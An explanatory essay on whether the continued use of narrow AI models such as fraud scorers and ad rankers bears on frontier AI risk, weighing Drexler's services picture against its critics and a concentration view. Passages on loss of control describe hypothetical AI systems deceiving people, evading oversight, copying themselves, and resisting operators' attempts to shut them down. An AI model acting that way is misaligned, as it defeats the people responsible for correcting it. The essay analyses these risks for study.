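# Does the continued use of narrow AI models tell us anything about frontier AI risk?

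## Narrow models, general agents and the inference in dispute

Machine-learning models are programs that learn patterns from data, and most of those in daily use do a single job, such as scoring card payments for fraud, ranking advertisements or looking for defects on a production line. A few companies also build general-purpose models, chiefly large language models, which can write, program, analyse data and operate other software. Warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe are mostly about these general models. Single-purpose models have stayed in use as the general ones improved, and people can draw very different lessons from that. It might mean that AI will remain a collection of separate tools, or we might learn nothing about safety from it, just as we learn nothing about supercomputers from the continued use of pocket calculators.

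### Three production models and an agent

A production model is a model in routine use inside a working product or business process. A typical example is Radar, the fraud detector of the payments company Stripe, which runs between a customer's click on "purchase" and the confirmation of the sale. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering post from about 2023, Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of the transaction in under 100 milliseconds. Its main output is one risk score per payment. According to Stripe's current documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, scores range from 0 to 99, 75 or more means high risk, and Radar blocks high-risk payments by default.

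Advertisement ranking is also a narrow prediction task, but the models used for it can be very large. Meta (2025) described GEM, a model that uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram to learn which advertisements they are likely to respond to. GEM passes what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. Meta trained it on thousands of graphics processors, at the scale of a large language model, and credited it with a 5% rise in advertisement conversions (purchases and similar responses) on Instagram in one quarter. Meta (2026) reported that by August 2026 the computation used to train GEM had grown fourfold in twelve months.

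At Audi's plant in Neckarsulm, Germany, a vision system looks for weld spatter, the metal droplets that welding leaves on a car's underbody. It marks each droplet with light, and a robot arm grinds it off, according to Volkswagen Group's *Audi scales up deployment of artificial intelligence in production*. Such systems can be brittle. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection cell in a kitchen-appliance factory that detects defects with about 85% accuracy. Its designers leave for future work the problem of adapting the model to new product variants and surface finishes without full retraining.

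OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, is a coding agent that runs on the company's general-purpose language models. A programmer gives it a goal in ordinary English, such as finding out why a website loads slowly and fixing it. The agent reads the code, forms a plan, edits files, runs tests and tries something else when the tests fail. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes the same pattern in agents generally, which break an objective into sub-tasks, choose tools, observe intermediate results and revise their approach. The model underlying Codex could also summarise a contract or plan a chemistry experiment, whereas Radar works only with payments.

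### Narrowness is not the same as lack of agency

A *narrow model* does one task or a few related tasks, because its developers either trained it only for those tasks or restricted it to them. A *general-purpose model* can do, or can easily be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Developers call it a *foundation model* when they build other models on it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools.

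Breadth and agency are separate dimensions, though they often appear together in discussions of AI risk. A trading algorithm that only buys and sells one class of shares is narrow, but it places orders without human approval. A language model that answers a single question about the French Revolution is broad but takes no action. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and policy specialists, defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain and gives chess as its example. A chess program pursues a goal and looks many moves ahead to reach it.

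A system can also be autonomous without planning. Radar stops a payment without human approval, but it doesn't plan or take a next step. A simple trading rule that reacts to each price change is autonomous in the same limited sense. An algorithm that sells a large holding over a day, timing its trades to avoid moving the price, is closer to an agent.

| System | Range of tasks | What it does without approval | Length of planning |
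|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud scorer | One | Blocks high-risk payments by default | None: one payment at a time |
| Advertisement ranker | One small family | Orders the advertisements a user sees | None: one display at a time |
| Weld inspection system | One | Marks defects and directs a robot arm | One car body |
| Trading algorithm | One | Places orders | From an instant to a day or so |
| Language model answering one question | Very wide | Nothing beyond the reply | One reply |
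| Coding agent | Very wide | Edits files and runs programs, within its permissions | Minutes to hours, sometimes longer |

How much a narrow model does by itself depends partly on the organisation that uses it. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which covers 13 banks that use AI, reports that their fraud models raise alerts in real time for expert investigators to follow up. All the banks keep people involved, though for some this means only review after the event, for instance when a client complains. None lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment. So two equally narrow fraud models can differ a good deal in autonomy, and a count of narrow models does not show how many of them act unsupervised.

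### What a count of "narrow AI" includes

Different kinds of AI system can do the same narrow job. A company that wants to sort customer complaints by topic, for example, has three options that would look the same to its customers. It could train a classifier from scratch on its own labelled complaints, which could do nothing else. It could buy access to a general language model and instruct it to sort complaints and refuse all other requests. Or it could have the general model label a million complaints and then train a small, cheap model to reproduce the labels, a technique called distillation.

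The difference matters a lot for safety. The classifier trained from scratch has no hidden abilities to unlock. The general model behind the complaints desk keeps most of its other abilities, and changing its instructions may be enough to make them available again. The distilled model is limited, but training it required a general model, so it is poor evidence that general models are unnecessary. The *Singapore Consensus* distinguishes an AI *model* from an AI *system*, which combines one or more models with other components such as interfaces and content filters. By that definition, the complaints desk is a narrow system that contains a general model.

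Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, classify models by how they were developed. Developers of a task-specific model start with a defined task and examples of correct answers, and they usually rebuild the model when the task changes. Developers of a general-purpose model train it to predict missing parts of its training data, without a particular use in mind. If a developer later fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) to make one kind of prediction, Wang and colleagues still class it as general-purpose. That seems the right choice for assessing what a model could do, but the task it is used for matters more when assessing what it does in practice.

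Companies add to the confusion by calling some narrow models "foundation models". Meta uses the term for GEM because hundreds of other models draw on it, although all of them deal with advertisements. In 2025 Stripe announced a "foundation model for payments", trained on tens of billions of transactions, and said that it captures signals specialised models miss. Both models are broad only within their own industries and could not do an unrelated task such as writing a letter.

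### The evidence that narrow models persist

With those cautions, the premise that narrow models remain numerous is sound. The best recent figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that firms had added new AI systems to their old ones. 76% of the financial technology companies and 73% of the traditional institutions were actively using "classical machine learning", the family that includes fraud scoring and credit assessment. For generative AI, which produces text, code or images, the shares were 69% and 75%, and for agents they were 57% and 45%.

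In these percentages, "active use" includes pilots. Firms chose whether to respond, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to do so. The survey counted firms rather than models, so a bank with a thousand risk models counts the same as a start-up with one. It also classified AI by technique, so a language model that only checks invoices would count as generative AI despite its narrow use. Because the survey covered a single point in time, it shows that firms still use the older techniques but not whether that use is rising or falling.

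The ECB's workshops covered a much smaller group in more detail. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection, and none used generative AI for either. They relied on established methods such as gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons for not using generative models for credit scoring. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the ECB newsletter article on the workshops, warns against generalising from so few banks. The workshops also took place in mid-2025, and general models have improved a great deal since.

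The GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that AI uses at 11 US federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative uses rose from 32 to 282. Non-generative uses therefore grew by about half, from 539 to 828, while their share of the total fell from 94% to 75%. This is a rough measure of the trend in narrow AI, because "not generative" is only a proxy for "narrow" and the agencies reported their own uses.

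A later federal inventory is bigger but less helpful. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put the 2025 total at more than 3,600 uses. Of those whose stage was known, nearly 60% were still in pilot or before deployment. Agencies had retired only about 9%, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 reported uses to 425 without any major change in what it was doing.

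Narrow models are still common, and in some places their numbers are still growing, but general models have been spreading faster. An argument that depends on narrow models holding back the spread of general ones needs more evidence than these figures provide.

### Frontier risk and the services picture

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" more broadly, for general-purpose systems as a whole. It also notes that most existing standards for managing AI risk address narrow systems and predate frontier systems.

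*Frontier risk* is the risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, and it has three usual routes. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or developing a weapon. In loss of control, a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot correct it or shut it down. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system does not resist control, but it fails where failure is extremely harmful. The routes differ in how much breadth and agency they require. Misuse requires a capable model, though it may only answer questions. Loss of control, as people usually imagine it, requires an agent. An accident requires neither, only that people depend on the system.

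People who work with production models mostly encounter problems other than frontier AI risk. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial firms, AI vendors and regulators about 22 risks, data privacy and unreliable outputs ranked highest. The emergence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans on all tasks, ranked 21st. It was chosen by 9%, although 44% expected it by 2030.

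Eric Drexler made the best-known attempt to connect specialised AI with the long-run danger. Earlier writing on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single mind-like agent pursuing its own goals. *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), Drexler's report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform. On this view, called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), advanced AI arrives as a growing range of task-focused services, including the development of further services. Together, these services could reach a superintelligent level. Agents would be one product among many rather than the source of progress. Drexler expected such a world to bring new risks of its own.

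### When a fact counts as evidence

The resemblance between the services picture and a world full of fraud scorers and advertisement rankers is weak evidence for that picture, because a fact supports a view only if the rival view made it less likely. A cough, for example, fits influenza and a common cold about equally well, so a doctor can learn little from a cough alone about which of the two a patient has. The *likelihood ratio* measures this support by dividing the probability of a fact if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival is true. If both views make the fact equally likely, the ratio is one and the fact gives no reason to favor either.

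Suppose a bank still detects fraud with gradient boosting. Someone who accepts the services picture would expect that, but so might someone who thinks a single general agent will one day endanger everyone. Whatever is happening in AI laboratories, a bank has good reason to keep a fast, cheap model that works until something clearly better comes along. The bank's choice therefore favors the services picture only if people who expect a dangerous general agent should also have expected the bank to have switched by now. That depends largely on what each side predicted and for what date, which supporters have not always made clear.

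There are four main views on what the continued use of narrow models shows. The first is that it supports the services picture, since buyers keep choosing specialised tools even when general ones are available. The second, the *concentration view*, is that it is irrelevant, because almost all catastrophic risk comes from a few general, agentic systems, however many narrow models are also in use. The third is that it is evidence of slow *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy as distinct from its invention, and so bears on how much time society has to adapt. The fourth is that it is itself a source of risk, because narrow systems can be dangerous when they interact.

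## The case that narrow models support the services picture

Drexler starts from the fact that AI is a product of research and development, which its makers sell or use to perform tasks. In *Reframing superintelligence*, he calls any task done for a client a *service*, and the client can be a person or another program. Translation, speech recognition and web search were the obvious examples in 2019. Inside a self-driving car, the vision component serves the planning component, so Drexler can treat even a machine that moves by itself as a set of services.

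### From separate services to general intelligence

Some customer will always want a task that a company's existing services don't cover. Drexler argues that other services can then build a new one, since building a service is also a task. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One system could interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Others could propose designs, train and test a model, and monitor and upgrade it after release. People did most of this work in 2019, but Drexler expected AI to take over one step after another. Once AI could do every step, the collection of services could do anything a general agent could, because it could build whatever it lacked. Drexler therefore treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so "comprehensive" in CAIS means in effect the same as "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence).

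AI progress could speed itself up in such a world, since better tools for designing AI would help build even better ones. Drexler describes this loop as running across an industry, whereas earlier writers had mostly described a single agent rewriting its own code. Developers gather data from many copies of a product, train a new version centrally, test it and release it, so a product such as a translation program doesn't need to be able to modify itself or design AI.

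A single AGI agent would need all the same functions, combined in one autonomous system. Drexler objects that theorists who assume such an agent hide the work of developing and coordinating its abilities, which gives "only the illusion of simplicity". He adds that anyone who thinks an agent could offer more than comprehensive services has either misunderstood the model or rejects it as unworkable. That follows from his definitions, but it means that the services picture could be challenged only by evidence about how developers organise AI's abilities, in one system or in many, and not by any demonstration of what a general agent can do.

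The safety argument rests on Drexler's claim that stronger optimisation can make an AI system less dangerous, though writers on AI risk often assume the opposite. He compares AI systems to vehicles, noting that a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. Abilities that a task doesn't need use computing power, so developers who optimise hard for the task will leave them out.

This holds only when the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalizes resource use and side effects. Card-fraud scoring meets these conditions well, because the model has to return one number in a fraction of a second and any extra reasoning would delay the sale. A system that tries to make as much money as possible on the internet does not meet them, and Drexler names that use as a danger.

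A service can have a narrow task and very broad knowledge. Drexler's favourite example is translation, which an AI system would do best if it had extensive knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. The job ends once the system has translated the text. Such a translator is a narrow model by the definition used here, but its knowledge is far broader than that of a fraud scorer, which is limited to payments. Most of the narrow models that companies run today are like the fraud scorer, so their safety record is little evidence of how safe the superhuman translators Drexler had in mind would be.

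### Description, forecast and advice

*Reframing superintelligence* distinguishes between a description of AI, a forecast, and a prescription for developing AI. Narrow models bear on each differently.

Drexler's description is that AI advances through increasingly automated research and development, and reaches users as applications that perform tasks. Fraud scorers, advertisement rankers and weld inspectors fit this easily, but the description may be too broad for that to be strong evidence, since a coding agent that repairs a slow website also performs a service. Drexler deliberately separates what a system does from how its developers build it, so his description would still be true if every bank replaced its fraud model with a language model. The continued use of narrow models is consistent with his description but not necessary for it.

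Drexler forecasts that services will spread until they cover nearly every task at a superintelligent level, probably before anyone builds a general agent of similar ability. A fraud model that has scored payments for years is poor evidence for this, because the forecast is about services expanding to new tasks and AI research becoming automated. The continued use of narrow models is relevant to one of its premises, that specialised components remain competitive when general ones are on sale. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and one of Drexler's main critics, expected services to come first and a single, more capable agent to overtake them later, which also implies that banks would still be using fraud models now.

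The continued use of narrow models is only weak evidence for the services picture, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the services picture made it 95% likely that banks would still run narrow fraud models in 2026, and the rival view made it 85% likely. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so someone who started out undecided should move from 50% to 53% in favour of the services picture. For a ratio of three, the rival view would have had to make this only about 32% likely, which means its supporters would have needed to predict that banks would probably have switched by now.

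Drexler advises developers to keep to the services pattern because he thinks it is safer. Many separate systems can compete, criticise each other's proposals and test each other for faults, and none of them needs to be a self-modifying agent with goals of its own. He also thinks people will adopt a safety measure more readily if it fits the direction development is already taking. Narrow models support that last point by showing that, for some tasks, developers give up nothing by following the recommended pattern. They do not show that the pattern is safe, because nobody, whatever their view of AI risk, expected a fraud scorer to escape human control. A fair test of its safety would need powerful services doing work that someone would otherwise have given to a powerful agent.

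Drexler also did not think that services were safe in themselves. He warned that they could help malicious people, make addictive products more addictive and develop agent-like behaviour when combined. People could also use them to build a dangerous AGI agent. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought someone would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it.

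### How large is a natural unit of service?

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson compared the dispute with an old one about the size of firms. People who worry about AGI expect a few giant agents, much as Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies. Hanson had argued for years that one self-improving system was unlikely to race ahead of the rest of the world, because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. He reads Drexler's argument as being about lumps in *tasks*. A lumpy service does a wide range of tasks and would be much less efficient if its developers split it up. With the wrong values, it would be frightening because it could do so many things. Hanson thought that Drexler and his critics disagreed about how big the lumps would be, but agreed that people can see and control what passes between services more easily than what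 happens inside one.

Economists study the same question about firms under the name "make or buy". A firm tends to make a component itself when the component has to fit closely with the firm's central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise, buying tends to be more efficient. For reasons like these, most scholars do not expect firms to become huge even without regulation. Hanson thought critics of the services picture were repeating two old mistakes by overestimating how easy it is to run a huge firm and to build a large program with little structure. He granted that machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but he still thought systems with a much wider scope would need much more structure.

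The continued use of narrow models is better evidence for Hanson's version than for Drexler's. If a company keeps a narrow model when it could buy a general one at a reasonable price, the natural unit for that task is probably small. But the tasks where narrow models survive are not a random sample. A fraud-scoring model, for example, turns payment details into a number, and the bank usually learns later whether it was right. The make-or-buy argument would predict a small unit there and a larger one where each step depends closely on the others, as in running a company or a long research project. Those are also the tasks where a badly behaved AI could do the most damage.

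Even within single industries, individual models seem to be growing rather than staying small and stable, as Meta's GEM and Stripe's payments model show, though they are some way from one system that does everything.

The comparison with firms has limits. Large firms are hard to run partly because managers don't know what their divisions are doing and employees have interests of their own. A neural network trained on many tasks doesn't obviously share these problems, though it has others, and copying it costs very little. Small services could also come from a large company. If one company ran ten thousand narrow services, power over them would be concentrated even though each service was small.

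### Would integrated systems win anyway?

Shah's main objection, which Hanson quotes, is based on the recent history of machine learning. Engineers used to build vision and language systems from separate, hand-designed stages. *End-to-end* training, in which one network learns to go from raw input to final answer, beat those designs in both fields, and Shah saw the same thing starting in robotics. Structured designs tend to arrive earlier because they need less computing power. Shah therefore expected Drexler's services to come before AGI, but a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

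Drexler replied in emails, which Shah published in part. He thought that people who expect a single agent to be more flexible or efficient have fallen for the same illusion of simplicity, because they overlook the mechanism inside the agent. Shah answered that he still expected opaque, integrated systems to replace modular ones, task by task, as data and computing power grew. But he thought it reasonable to expect these systems to be specialised for bounded tasks and not to search for long-term plans. His remaining worry was that a system might acquire goals of its own during training.

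That concession matters because a model can be both narrow and trained end to end, like a fraud model that learns to go straight from payment records to a risk score. Drexler accepted end-to-end training for individual components, and where it succeeded, it mostly replaced hand-built stages *within* a task. A critic who argues from there to one system for every task must also assume that learning many tasks together makes a system better at each of them, or at least cheaper. The survival of narrow models is some evidence against that assumption for the tasks on which they survive, though it is no evidence against Shah's history.

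In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His example of a task that is hard to divide was writing the essay itself. He needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he formed through conversation and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. It wasn't clear how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing.

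Ngo did not deny that an AGI might have modules, but objected to modules whose roles people must specify or at least understand, because people don't know which ways of dividing up thought work best. Ngo pointed out that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent. Many services would also need the same abilities, so merging them would be efficient.

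Combining the services raises a further problem. Ngo imagined an overseer that assigns work to other services over long periods. It would need broad knowledge, planning ability and perhaps very long tasks. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Companies might create something similar unintentionally. A chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice has no reason to stay, and the company might then give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

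Shah criticized the services picture but defended parts of it in the discussion under Ngo's essay. Shah argued that broad understanding does not make a service dangerous, citing translation as an example. In Shah's view, the danger comes from long-term goals, and the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Shah added that requiring human approval for important decisions need not slow a company much if AI advisers do most of the thinking. Ngo thought the AI would then be like a chief executive and people like a board of directors, able to do little more than stop it. They eventually agreed that the main question was how well complex tasks can be broken into smaller ones. For precedents, Ngo looked to evolution, which produced general intelligence in the form of agents, while Shah gave more weight to the history of technology, in which people have mostly built tools for particular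 jobs.

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised a different problem, the order in which services arrive. Many services that increase risk only need to solve technical problems, so fairly narrow systems could provide them early. Services that reduce risk, such as judging how a new technology will disrupt society, seem to need general reasoning and might come late. If Dai is right, a world of narrow services could be quite dangerous for a time even without a general agent. Dai also questioned Drexler's expectation that people would have time to use advanced services to prepare defences before AGI agents appeared, since someone might use the same services to build an agent at once. Shah replied that, on Drexler's view, people would have little reason to rush to build an agent, because services could already do whatever it could.

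We can't settle most of this by looking at the narrow models now in use. They show that some valuable tasks can be broken down well into smaller ones, which Ngo never denied. Neither Ngo's point about the overseer nor Dai's worry about timing depends on whether banks still use narrow models such as gradient boosting.

### What Drexler did not foresee

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Drexler reviewed most of the report's sections. He thought its abstract model still fitted reality well. But he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and had not anticipated that one kind of general model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code.

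His revised principle was that generality facilitates specialisation. Developers can adapt a general model to one role with further training or instructions, and the result is often better, cheaper or more reliable in that role. Matthew Barnett, who looked back at the report in the same year, judged it less favourably and thought it had left out something crucial by neglecting foundation models.

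Drexler also revised his views on agents. In 2019 he had written that AGI would require conceptual breakthroughs but services would not. Language models led him to think that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely, although he still saw little value in them. Language models also showed that one system could contain a wide range of abilities, which significantly weakened his argument about hidden complexity, though in his view not decisively. And because these models could play many characters, including an AI with plans for world conquest, it was little comfort that they had no goals by default.

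He also rejected the idea that his report denies the risk from agents. Under the services model, he wrote, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably. He wanted to add other kinds of system to the discussion, and he expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power. Anyone who cites narrow models to dismiss the danger of agents therefore goes further than Drexler does.

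The 2023 revision makes the services picture more realistic, but it also makes narrow models weaker evidence for it. If a company wants to sort customer complaints, the 2019 version most naturally predicted a classifier built for that job. The revised version fits a general model instructed to sort complaints, or a small model distilled from it, just as well. The picture therefore holds whether the company keeps its old classifier or discards it. It would count against the picture if a company gave one agent broad authority over purchasing, hiring and customer service, with no separable parts that people could inspect, and found that this worked better.

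### Where Drexler stands now

Drexler is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, according to *About the Author*, and publishes his ideas in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that in 2019 he had "no idea" how strong and general language models could become, but that the broader picture "remains intact". He now treats generality as another specialised role. In his account, large models interpret requests, keep track of context and delegate tasks, while smaller ones supply detailed knowledge of a field and do most of the routine work.

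His economic case for this rests on how much computation it takes to train models of different sizes. The computation grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers usually increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model one tenth as large needs about one hundredth as much. The computation for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, which together would have ten times as many parameters. It could also train 10,000 models with 5 billion each, which together would have a hundred times as many.

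The totals overstate the advantage, because each small model would have to learn the same grammar and common facts separately. Drexler also says that the calculation covers only computation. Specialised models need experts to choose the task, prepare data and check results, and those experts work in hospitals and engineering departments more often than in AI companies. He thinks this is why companies have invested in general models, and why training one model on everything has been the easiest approach. He expects AI assistants to remove much of this obstacle by guiding experts through the work.

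His evidence that industry is already moving this way is thin. One example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools. For the wider trend, he relies on a footnote that one AI system wrote from another's research. He had not checked the footnote and told readers not to cite it as fact.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* also acknowledges a danger close to the one Ngo described in 2019. A model that specialises in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having few abilities of its own. Drexler thinks developers can manage this by limiting what the coordinator knows and monitoring which specialists it calls. He regards that as easier than preventing deception by one large system, and he may be right. But the coordinator is a general model, and directing narrow models doesn't guarantee that it's safe.

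In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and compares a well-organised AI system to a human institution. Some AI systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, people would choose, and specialised systems would carry out tasks with fixed budgets. He accepts that someone may build unified agents, and he accepts the standard argument that a system with unlimited goals would tend to seek resources and protect itself. But he thinks such goals result from design choices and are not necessary for high intelligence. He says his aim is to work out what would have to be true for AI to go well, not to make predictions.

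Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, makes a similar point after more than ten years of reading Drexler. Cotton-Barratt takes the work as a description of what people *could* build, rather than a straight prediction or quite a prescription. If that is right, narrow models in daily use show that part of the option is real and affordable, but however many there are, they cannot show that people will choose it for the tasks that matter most. Cotton-Barratt also lists questions on which Drexler says little, including when people would want agents even with many powerful services available, and what it means that only a few companies can afford to train the largest models.

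## The case that risk lies in a few general systems

Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable AI systems. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Supporters of the concentration view think almost all catastrophic risk comes from the handful of systems at this level.

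### What a catastrophe would require

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The ordinary failures of narrow models cause far less harm. If Stripe's Radar misjudged every payment for a day, shops would lose a lot of money and Stripe would switch it off.

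To do much more harm, a system needs dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers, helping to design a biological weapon or speeding up AI research. A malicious person using the system can do the planning, but a system that acts against its operators' wishes has to plan for itself. Its planning has to be broad, because the operators can revoke its passwords, disconnect its servers, warn other companies or call the police. A chess program plans better than any person, but only on the board, so it can do nothing about someone who unplugs it. A system that people could not stop would have to anticipate every kind of countermeasure and keep working without help for as long as they kept trying.

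Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities of an AI system that could contribute to loss of control: acting autonomously on long plans, deceiving people, inferring what people believe and intend, recognising its situation (including whether it is in a test), evading oversight, persuading people, and copying itself to other machines. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough. The system would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people's intentions, and people would have to deploy it with enough access and permissions to do damage.

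Narrow models sometimes have a great deal of access. A program that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid helps run critical infrastructure and may act without approval. It could cause a serious blackout, but it can't deceive engineers or copy itself elsewhere when they try to replace it. Loss of control requires ability, tendency and access together, so a system without the relevant abilities adds nothing to that risk, however important its job.

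AI companies test for dangerous abilities mainly in general models. Chin reports that they broadly agree on testing for three threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 language models and seven kinds of danger. One of these is self-replication, in which an agent copies its own weights and code to another machine and gets the copy running, and it would be pointless to test Radar for this. None of the 18 models crossed the Lab's "red lines", but the Lab tested only models available by July 2025, and frontier models have advanced a lot since then.

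The gap between narrow and general models may also widen. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI systems become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Longer tasks require more initiative, and AI companies want agents because customers and investors do. None of this applies to a fraud-detection model. Its developers reward it only for accurate scores, and initiative would not make the scores more accurate. The best fraud-detection model may therefore be no more dangerous than an average one, whereas the best general model is probably among the most dangerous. If so, anyone assessing catastrophic risk should study the most capable systems rather than typical ones.

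### Scope is not a finding

The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar scope. It covers only general-purpose AI and focuses on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition was broader and also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

That scope only weakly supports the concentration view. Bengio and colleagues chose it because scientists understand frontier AI least and because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the broader effects of AI. They did not compare narrow models with general ones and find the narrow ones safe. They also define general-purpose AI broadly enough to include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt it to many tasks. Other people would call it narrow, and they would then have to allow for dangerous specialised models in biology.

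Definitions can make the concentration view look stronger than it is. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, defines frontier risks as high-severity risks associated with general-purpose models, so narrow models by definition can't contribute to frontier risk, whatever harm they cause. The claim to test is that general systems account for nearly all catastrophic risk from any kind of AI.

### Aliens watching the early Earth

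An analogy from an online discussion of AI agency imagines aliens who observe the early Earth and debate whether its animals pose a risk. One alien points out that basically no animals are agentic, and that a whole career of studying them has not turned up an exception. The reply is that all the risk comes from the agentic animals. They would be a tiny minority, but agency would give them such an advantage that they would seem to take over the world very quickly.

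The analogy is a good warning about sampling. An alien who counted beetles would have found plenty of them whether or not humans were about to evolve, so the count would not have helped it predict which would happen. Beetles continued to thrive after humans appeared and still far outnumber us, so their survival is no evidence about how much power humans have. Similarly, narrow models could remain common long after a general system had become dangerous.

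The analogy is weaker as an argument about agency. Many animals are agents by the definition used here, since a wolf pack, for example, pursues a goal over many steps. Humans differed mainly in breadth, since they could talk, learn from each other and plan for situations they had never met. The analogy therefore supports worrying about *general* agents. Humans also came to dominate as a large population that built up knowledge over many generations, so the analogy fits a single system escaping from a laboratory less well.

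The aliens could only watch, whereas developers decide which systems to train, and they test them and can restrict them. The analogy also relies on a single case, which we know about only because it happened. That case shows that a rare kind of creature can come to dominate, but not how likely that is.

Finally, smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, although the virus has no agency. This is a reason to doubt that every catastrophe needs a capable agent, and it leaves open the possibility that many narrow systems could cause one by failing together.

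### A sum with invented numbers

Suppose that a million narrow models are in use, and that each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years. Suppose that there are also five frontier systems, each with a 1% chance. For chances as small as those of the narrow models, simple addition is accurate enough:

1,000,000 × 0.000000000001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Each frontier system has a 99% chance of *not* causing a catastrophe. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one does is:

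1 − 0.99⁵ = 1 − 0.951 = 0.049, or about 4.9%.

Under these assumptions, the five frontier systems are about 49,000 times as dangerous as the million narrow models together. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, each narrow model would need a chance of about 5 in 100 million, 50,000 times what we assumed.

| Chance per narrow model | Chance per frontier system | A million narrow models | Five frontier systems |
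|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1% | 1 in a million | 4.9% |
| 5 in 100 million | 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Someone who thought frontier systems were a thousand times safer than the 1% figure implies could still conclude that they carry most of the risk. Doubling the number of narrow models would add only one in a million to the total, while a sixth frontier system, at 1%, would add almost a percentage point. Supporters of the concentration view therefore regard the continued use of narrow models as irrelevant.

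The weak point is the figure of one in a trillion, because no safety record could establish it. When something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a standard statistical rule lets us be about 95% confident that its chance is below 3/*n* per trial. If a million narrow models ran for ten years without a catastrophe, that limit would be 3 in a million per model, which is 60 times the level at which narrow models would match the frontier systems. Confidence that narrow models are much safer than that limit has to come from knowing what they can and can't do.

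The sum also assumes that the systems fail independently. Developers use similar training methods, so a flaw in one frontier system may well exist in the others. If all five always failed together, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1% rather than 4.9%, though the catastrophe might be worse. If no two ever failed in the same decade, the chance would be 5%. Correlation between failures therefore changes the frontier total by at most a factor of five.

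The chance that at least one narrow model causes a catastrophe *by itself* is at most the sum of the models' separate chances, one in a million, even if their failures are dependent. But that sum leaves out any catastrophe that happens only when many narrow models fail at once. Such a catastrophe could be much more likely than one in a million, and we would have to estimate its chance separately.

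### Frontier models in real systems

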